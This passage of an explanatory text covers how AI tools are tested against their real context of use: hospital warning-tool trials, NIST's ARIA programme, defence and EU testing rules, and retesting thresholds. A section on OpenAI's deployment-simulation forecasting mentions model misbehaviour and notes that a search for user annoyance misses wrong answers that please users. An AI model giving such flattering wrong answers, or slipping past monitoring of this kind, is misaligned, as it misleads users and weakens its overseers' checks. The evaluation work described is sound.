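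Users have seldom deliberately chosen to take part. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the developers it studied use chats to train models unless the user opts out, and that some offer no way to opt out. Participants in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) chose whether to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories and were paid. That is better consent but probably a less typical sample, since people can withhold whatever embarrasses them. OpenAI has the same doubt about WildChat, a public collection of volunteered conversations, and adds that people's use of AI has changed since they shared those chats. Outside researchers often have no better data, because companies can't share private conversations.

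OpenAI has also turned its logs into a test for models it hasn't yet released. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, up to a point where the user has just written something.
2. Remove the current model's reply and have the new model write one, in surroundings like those of the real product.
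3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Estimate how often each known kind will occur after release.
5. Release the model, measure the same things in real conversations and compare them with the forecast.

This matches the context of test to the context of use more closely than most benchmarks, because the users, their tasks and their clumsy wording are all real. The fifth step is the most valuable, since few testers find out how wrong they were. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that in tests with GPT-5 models, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. That is a modest standard, however, because a forecast that a failure will rise from one in 10,000 conversations to two in 10,000 would count as correct even if the real figure was fifty in 10,000.

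The method also has a gap that the interdependence analysis would predict, because the user's earlier messages were replies to the old model and the new one might have led the conversation elsewhere. This may matter less than expected, since simulating several further turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments. Old conversations seem less likely to cover new uses. For example, if people start sharing their tax returns only once a more capable model is available, a sample of last month's conversations won't include that use.

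OpenAI also uses signs of user annoyance to decide where to look for misbehaviour. Language models search past conversations for points where the user's mood worsened and assess whether ChatGPT's behaviour could have caused the change. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain misbehaviour. The search will miss wrong answers that please the user, which may be the more dangerous failures in medical or financial advice.

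### Whether logging really disturbs nobody

ARLIS liked passive collection because operators can carry on working as usual. Nobody has to fill in a form, but people can still object to being recorded.

Patients usually aren't asked for consent. Stanford's ethics board decided that the threshold study wasn't research on human participants and didn't require it, and the Zurich researchers obtained a waiver. For *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, British hospitals could approve a silent trial as a service evaluation, since the output affected nobody's care. These decisions are defensible, because asking every patient would be slow and those who refused might differ from the rest. But families surveyed by Kwong and colleagues didn't understand how the model would be used in their care. A ward notice and a leaflet could explain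 this at almost no cost.

Staff have more to lose from passive data collection. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* explains that American hospitals log who opens which record because privacy law requires it. Researchers now use the same logs to study how clinicians work, and a manager could use them to find out which nurses are slow to open alerts. Replacing names with codes gives little protection on a night shift with two nurses, because anyone with the rota can work out who is who.

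People who know a number will be held against them tend to change the number, as the staff did when they silenced overdue warnings without taking a reading. If "seen, no action" starts to look bad in a monthly report, nurses will learn to tap "patient reviewed" instead, and the log will look better without any change in care.

Keeping the log secret might prevent this for a while. But it would mean spying on employees, and once they found out, they would have good reason to distrust the tool and any later ones. It is better to tell them what the application records, who can see it and for how long, and to agree with their representatives that managers won't use it to judge individuals. The hospital's records already contained the times of vital signs before the announcement, so the tester can check for a sudden improvement that week. If the improvement fades after a month, the tester should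 leave that month out of the main result and report it separately.

The tool can disturb people far more than the log does. A nurse who gets a false alarm is taking part in an experiment, and so is a patient whom nobody visits because the tool sent no alert. If the Toronto model had gone live without its silent trial, it would have marked every kidney as a likely case for surgery. Hundreds of hospitals had installed Epic's first sepsis model before an outside team published disappointing validation results for it. Before launch, the hospital should therefore write down which results would make it switch the tool off, and give somebody the time to read the log every week and the authority to act on it.

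## Judging whether the match is close enough and when to test again

A hospital that has run a silent trial of a warning tool, launched it in stages and kept reading its logs has good evidence of how the tool performs on its own wards. If a second hospital wants to buy the tool based on that evidence but lacks the resources to repeat every test, someone there has to decide which results also apply to its wards.

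### Comparing the evidence with the second hospital

Before reading the supplier's report, the person deciding should write down the specific claim that the evidence has to support, with a pass mark. For example, the claim could be that at least half of the warnings come an hour or more before the patient enters intensive care, and that staff using the tool reach at least 85% of deteriorating patients in time.

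Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, suggest writing a "Context Brief" that lists the people with a stake, the likely uses, the constraints, the decisions ahead and the open questions. For each question, the brief notes whether it could be answered from the system's outputs alone or whether someone has to observe the system in use. Their example is a rail operator buying software to rank job applicants. The operator wants to know, among other things, whether the software saves staff time or creates rework, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

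With the claim written, the procedure has four steps:

1. List the parts of the context of use at the second hospital, from observation of its own wards.
2. Write beside each part what the test had. If the test report leaves something out, count it as a difference.
3. For each difference, ask whether it could change the result, in which direction and by roughly how much.
4. Accept the evidence, limit the permitted use, or test further.

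Thomas and Bevan's handbook describes a similar comparison for people who can still change the test. A buyer cannot change the test, so the direction of each difference matters more. If conditions at the first hospital were harder than at the second, that difference is no reason to reject a good result.

Here is the comparison for two invented hospitals.

| Part of the context | First hospital (test) | Second hospital (use) | Likely effect | Decision |
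|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 12% have chronic lung disease | 12% | None | Accept |
| Workload | Ten patients per nurse | Seven | Probably better | Accept |
| Entry of readings | 10 minutes after measurement | 45 minutes on six wards that use paper, 5 on two with connected monitors | Worse on the paper wards | Limit use to the two monitored wards |
| Nurses | 5% from agencies | 25% from agencies | Somewhat worse | Test further |
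| Help at night | Response team in the building | Doctor on call from home | Worse, by an unknown amount | Test further |
| Records software | Supplier A | Supplier B | Unknown, possibly large | Test further |

We can calculate the effect of the delay in entering readings if we again assume that warning times, counted from the measurement, are spread evenly between 0 and 200 minutes. At the first hospital, 65% of warnings leave at least an hour to act. At the second, 67.5% would on the monitored wards, but only 47.5% would on the paper wards, which is below the pass mark. The second hospital can therefore start with the monitored wards and add the others when they get monitors.

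For the agency nurses, it helps to calculate how low their results would have to be to change the decision. Suppose that in the test permanent nurses reached 92% of patients in time and agency nurses reached 76%. With a quarter of its nurses from agencies, the second hospital would expect 0.75 × 92 + 0.25 × 76 = 88%, and would pass. It would still pass if agency nurses reached only 64%. But if the 76% comes from six agency nurses with 15 patients each, and the within-person correlation is 0.2, the true figure could plausibly be from 59% to 93%. The hospital would fail at the low end of that range, so it needs results from more agency nurses.

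Limiting use to daytime may not solve the problem of nights, because a nurse who has relied on alerts all day may take a silent phone at nine in the evening as a sign that her patients are well. A limit only helps if staff can follow it without having to remember it, so a limit by ward is safer than a limit by hour.

Nobody can predict the effect of the records software from a description. In the Toronto kidney study, a change of image format was the main reason a good model did no better than guessing. When an effect could be large and its direction is unknown, the buyer should test, no matter how well everything else matches.

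Differences can also combine. A ward may cope with an agency nurse, or with its doctor being at home, but both on the same night could be much worse than either alone. After going through the table row by row, the buyer should add the worst plausible combinations to the further tests.

### Choosing a method for each gap

The psychologist Joseph McGrath argued in the early 1980s that a researcher wants three things from a study: results that hold for many kinds of people, precise control over what happens, and a realistic setting. No single method can maximise all three, because improving one usually weakens another. If a tester fixes how often patients interrupt the nurse, the setting becomes less realistic. A long study of one real ward is realistic but covers few people. A survey of nurses at fifty hospitals covers many people, but it gives the researcher no control over what happens and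 takes place away from the work.

McGrath concluded that researchers should combine methods with different weaknesses. The ratings below are rough judgements of how each method usually performs.

| | Simulation | Field exercise | Wargame | Passive data collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Low to fairly high, without real stakes | High for people and equipment, but with staged events | Low for surroundings, higher for disagreement and surprise | Highest |
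| Control | High | Moderate | Moderate, since players choose their own moves | Low, unless the hospital randomises who gets the tool |
| Cost | Moderate with people, low with simulated users | High | Moderate | Low per case once the logging works |
| Repetitions | Up to hundreds with people, many thousands with simulated users | A few dozen at most | A few | Thousands |
| Risk to people | Very low | Some, especially near real patients or aircraft | Very low | Real, unless the tool runs silently |

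The table leaves out generality because generality depends less on the method than on how many kinds of people and places the tester includes. Repeating a test in the same setting doesn't add generality, so even ten thousand alerts from one ward are evidence only about that ward.

A large randomised trial on working wards, such as CONCERN's, has nearly everything a close match needs, but even that trial couldn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the training given alongside it.

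The second hospital could examine each gap with a different method. A simulation can test twenty agency nurses on the same kinds of patient. A field exercise on several nights can show how long the doctor takes to arrive from home. A silent trial on the two monitored wards can check the records software. A wargame would be useful only if managers expected several wards to compete for the same doctor.

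### Linking what people did, felt and said

Combining methods works best when the results come from the same people. The Pentagon's 2024 framework for testing how people work with AI, listed on ai.mil, calls this triangulation. The tester records a person's behaviour, surveys and interviews them, then links all three sets of results to that person and to the outcome of their mission.

The link matters because averages can hide the problem. Suppose 20 nurses each see five wrong outputs. The ten who trust the tool most correct one of the five, and the ten who trust it least correct four. Separate averages would show only that nurses trust the tool moderately and correct half of its errors. Linking the two measures shows that the nurses who trust the tool most miss 80% of its errors, and interviews with those ten could reveal why.

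On the ward, a code for each participant and each simulated patient is enough to link the interviews to the log. An interview could then clarify an ambiguous log entry, such as the alert that stayed unopened for eight minutes.

Agreement between the three kinds of evidence is less reassuring if they share a source of error. A survey and an interview both depend on what the nurse remembers and is willing to admit, so their agreement with each other shouldn't override the record of what she did.

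### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST has tried a similar combination on chatbots in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA. The *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes the programme's three kinds of test. Model testing confirms what the developer claims the application can do. In red teaming, people try to provoke failures. Field testing examines good and bad effects in regular use.

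*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports on a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The applications had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around a person's diet, or plan a trip. These harmless tasks stand in for dangerous ones. For example, a plot twist represents private or hazardous information that a chatbot should withhold. This makes testing safe, but a chatbot that withholds plot twists may still reveal a patient's records.

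Model testing used a short fixed list of prompts. Field testers asked about their own trips, diets and favourite series for as long as they liked, then filled in a questionnaire. Annotators also judged the conversations. NIST (2025) gives example scores on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

| Annotators' risk score | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
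| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

The rows cover different applications doing different tasks, so NIST warns against comparing them. Within a row, results differed greatly between kinds of test. The trip planner looked almost free of risk on fixed prompts and considerably worse with real users, while the meal planner looked better with real users. The mix of cases is one likely reason. The meal planner's fixed prompts included requests for hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, for someone with coeliac disease and for someone who wanted them "the more raw, the better", and ordinary users may have asked for easier meals. The annotators' questions also differed somewhat between the tests.

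Users and annotators also disagreed in field testing. The television guide's risk score was 5.00 based on users' answers and 3.58 based on annotators' scores, while the trip planner's was 1.67 from users and 3.06 from annotators. A traveller who has not yet taken the trip may not notice a wrong bus route.

In all three examples, NIST averages users' and annotators' scores within each test level, and the overall score equals the worst of the three results. This is a sensible rule for safety, because a good result on fixed prompts can't compensate for a bad one with users. But the judgements behind the scores are uncertain. Annotators answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 cases when judging whether an application had broken its rules.

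*Branching Out* (2025) explains how NIST combines the scores. It presents them in a way meant to prevent readers from ranking models, because the pilot did not yet account for measurement uncertainty. ARIA is also not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. An organisation that wants to run its own version can use the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which NIST published in September 2026.

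### The case against close matching

Some psychologists object to the idea of ecological validity. Egon Brunswik, who coined the term in the 1940s, used it to mean how reliably a cue indicates something in the world, such as how well an object's apparent size indicates its distance. Later researchers used it to mean that a study resembles "real life". In 2020 Gijs Holleman and colleagues argued that this second meaning is too vague to guide research because it doesn't specify which part of life a study should resemble, and that researchers should instead describe the particular context they care about.

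This criticism is right about the term and fits the procedure for the second hospital, which never requires judging whether a test is realistic overall. A tester told that a simulation needs to be "more ecologically valid" might spend the budget on real hospital beds, but one told that readings arrive 45 minutes late on the real ward can reproduce the delay for almost nothing.

Local testing makes tools harder to compare. If every hospital tests a tool on its own patients with its own nurses, nobody can tell which of five tools is best. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that takes the opposite approach. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it will compare models using identical criteria and data kept out of their training. Bennet's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that the first phase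 covers quantum science, genomics and public safety. Such a test is useful for making a shortlist, but it can't show how a fire service would use the top-scoring model.

Several proposals try to connect local studies with comparable measures. *CIRCLE* (2026) proposes a repeating cycle of evaluation to get beyond studying AI "one context at a time". Briggs, Westling and Skeadas apply this cycle to planning field tests and red teaming in *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*. Schwartz and Waters are launching a forum that would have large panels of people use commercial AI systems remotely on realistic tasks, then turn the results into standard indicators of usefulness, friction and resilience. They complain that a figure such as an "11% hallucination rate" rarely comes with an explanation of 11% of what, for whom and under which conditions.

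These are plans more than results. They are less independent than they look, since Reva Schwartz was first author of the ARIA pilot plan and an author of both the forum's proposal and the paper on context specification. The remote panels and substitute tasks also remove some of the context the forum wants to capture, such as the hospital ward when a nurse plays a nurse from home.

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft on which public comment closed on 6 October 2026, offers a flexible method as a compromise. It describes four stages for assembling a customised assessment from a set of test events and tools. Hospitals could take a simpler approach in which each uses 60 simulated patients, 40 of them the same everywhere and 20 written to reflect local conditions. The 40 shared patients would allow comparisons between tools, and the other 20 would help each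 hospital with its own decision.

Delay has a cost as well. If the tool worked as well as the CONCERN programme, which had one fewer death per 250 patients, a hospital with 1,000 patients a month would lose four people for each month it waited. Whether a test is worth the wait depends on how likely the tool is to fail and how long a failure would go unnoticed. Let *q* be the chance that the tool helps, *b* the number of patients it would save each month if it does, and *h* the number it would harm each month if it doesn't. Let *t* be the length of the test in months, and *T* the months that a harmful tool would stay in use without one. If the test reliably catches a harmful tool, it is worth the delay when

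(1 − *q*)*hT* > *qbt*

If *q* is 80%, *b* and *h* are equal, and a harmful tool would run for a year, a test of up to three months is worthwhile. If people could use good logs to find the harm within three months, the longest worthwhile test would be about three weeks. Careful monitoring can therefore partly replace testing before release, provided somebody can switch the tool off and the early harm isn't catastrophic.

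Much testing also takes less time than its critics assume. At 20 minutes each, the 108 simulated ward runs described earlier would take 36 hours. A silent trial delays the benefit, but the hospital can train staff and install monitors during the trial.

### What official rules ask for

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that testers struggle to generalise from particular tests of AI, partly because outputs are unpredictable, small changes in input can alter them, and developers change configurations quickly. It recommends involving testers from the start of development. The department's separate guidebook on autonomous systems (September 2025) calls for repeated evaluation as a system's abilities grow. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, adds that technical measures may not correlate directly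 with performance in operations.

The Department of Defense's operational test manual of December 2024 is stricter. It requires an independent set of test data that developers never see and that shares no cases with their own data. The set must represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include conditions that were missing from training. It should also grow over time. Testers must evaluate the AI together with its users and the rest of the system, and continue testing after it enters service. A hospital could apply the rule on unseen data by withholding the data of its 20 local patients from the supplier.

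In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees this work, to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader). The Pentagon expected the reorganisation to save more than $300 million a year. Operational testing remained a legal requirement, but fewer people now check whether the tests are adequate.

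Pressure to adopt AI quickly has also grown. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that requires frontier models, the most capable ones available, to be adopted within 30 days of release. The strategy also set up a board that can waive testing requirements that are not in statute. The board can presumably waive much of the manual, but not the laws on operational testing of weapons. The manual as issued left out generative AI, so it had no procedure for the models with the tightest deadline.

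Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of many older barriers to speed long overdue, but they say the Pentagon hasn't matched it with the staff and infrastructure for evaluation. They argue that operators won't trust a model if nobody has identified how it fails, and will work around it. Thirty days is enough to rerun a prepared set of simulated cases on a new model, but not to prepare the set or to learn how people use the model after three months.

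The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices that use AI. Article 10 comes closest to requiring a match of contexts. Training and testing data must take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional setting of use, as far as the system's purpose requires. Article 60 lets developers of certain high-risk systems, such as hiring software, test them in real conditions before release. Developers need an approved plan and, as a rule, participants' informed consent. People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. The test can normally last up to six months and be extended once. A separate law covers clinical investigations of medical devices. After release, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life.

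The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without giving a number. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) proposes choosing robustness tests according to the use, the data and the type of model. For software that reads CT scans, the tests could vary the scanner model, the patient's size and the radiation dose.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk requirements and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A buyer should check the current consolidated text before relying on these dates, but a hospital has good reason to monitor its tool whichever date applies.

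### When to test again

When a hospital accepts the evidence, it accepts it for one version of the tool in one setting. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) endorsed an earlier recommendation to make testing a continuous part of development, deployment and maintenance. Hospitals cannot test everything continuously, so each one needs a list of the changes that trigger a new test, with the extent of testing matched to the change.

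| What changes | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier retrains the model or compresses it to run on a phone | All the fixed test cases, then a short silent trial |
| Users | Healthcare assistants start receiving the alerts | Simulation with the new users |
| Task | Managers use the scores to decide which ward can spare staff | A new workflow analysis and new test cases |
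| Data source | The hospital buys different monitors or records software | A silent trial |
| Procedure | The doctor on call moves from the building to home | A field exercise |
| Adversary | An opponent finds a decoy that fools a military drone | Free play against the new tactic |

Retraining counts as a new version even if the data stay the same because, according to the manual, the same training inputs can produce different models. If the software runs on the supplier's computers, the hospital might never notice the change. Its contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice of every update and to keep the old version available until the new one has passed testing.

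The change of task is the hardest to notice because it involves no new installation. The easiest way to find it is probably to interview nurses and managers occasionally about what they now use the scores for.

Some changes have no visible cause, so the hospital also needs a numerical threshold for investigating. Suppose 40% of alerts are normally correct and the ward gets 200 a month. Chance alone will move the monthly figure by about 3.5 percentage points (one standard deviation, √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200)). If the hospital investigates whenever the figure falls by two standard deviations, to about 33%, it has roughly a one-in-four chance of a needless investigation within a year. Waiting for a fall of three, to about 30%, makes needless investigations rare but lets a moderate decline continue for longer. The 30% threshold suits a tool whose errors nurses usually catch; otherwise, 33% is the better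 choice.

A fall in the figure should prompt an investigation before anyone blames the model, because successful alerts can also lower it. The random checks on unflagged patients must continue too.

While the hospital investigates, it also has to choose whether to go back to the previous version, restrict the tool to the wards where it still performs well, or switch it off. The questions for teams on ai.mil include whether they have set clear indicators for retiring a system. For the ward, the hospital could decide to switch the tool off if two random checks in a row suggest that it catches fewer than half of deteriorating patients. It would then need to tell nurses before their next shift, because some of them will have stopped looking for the signs of deterioration themselves.
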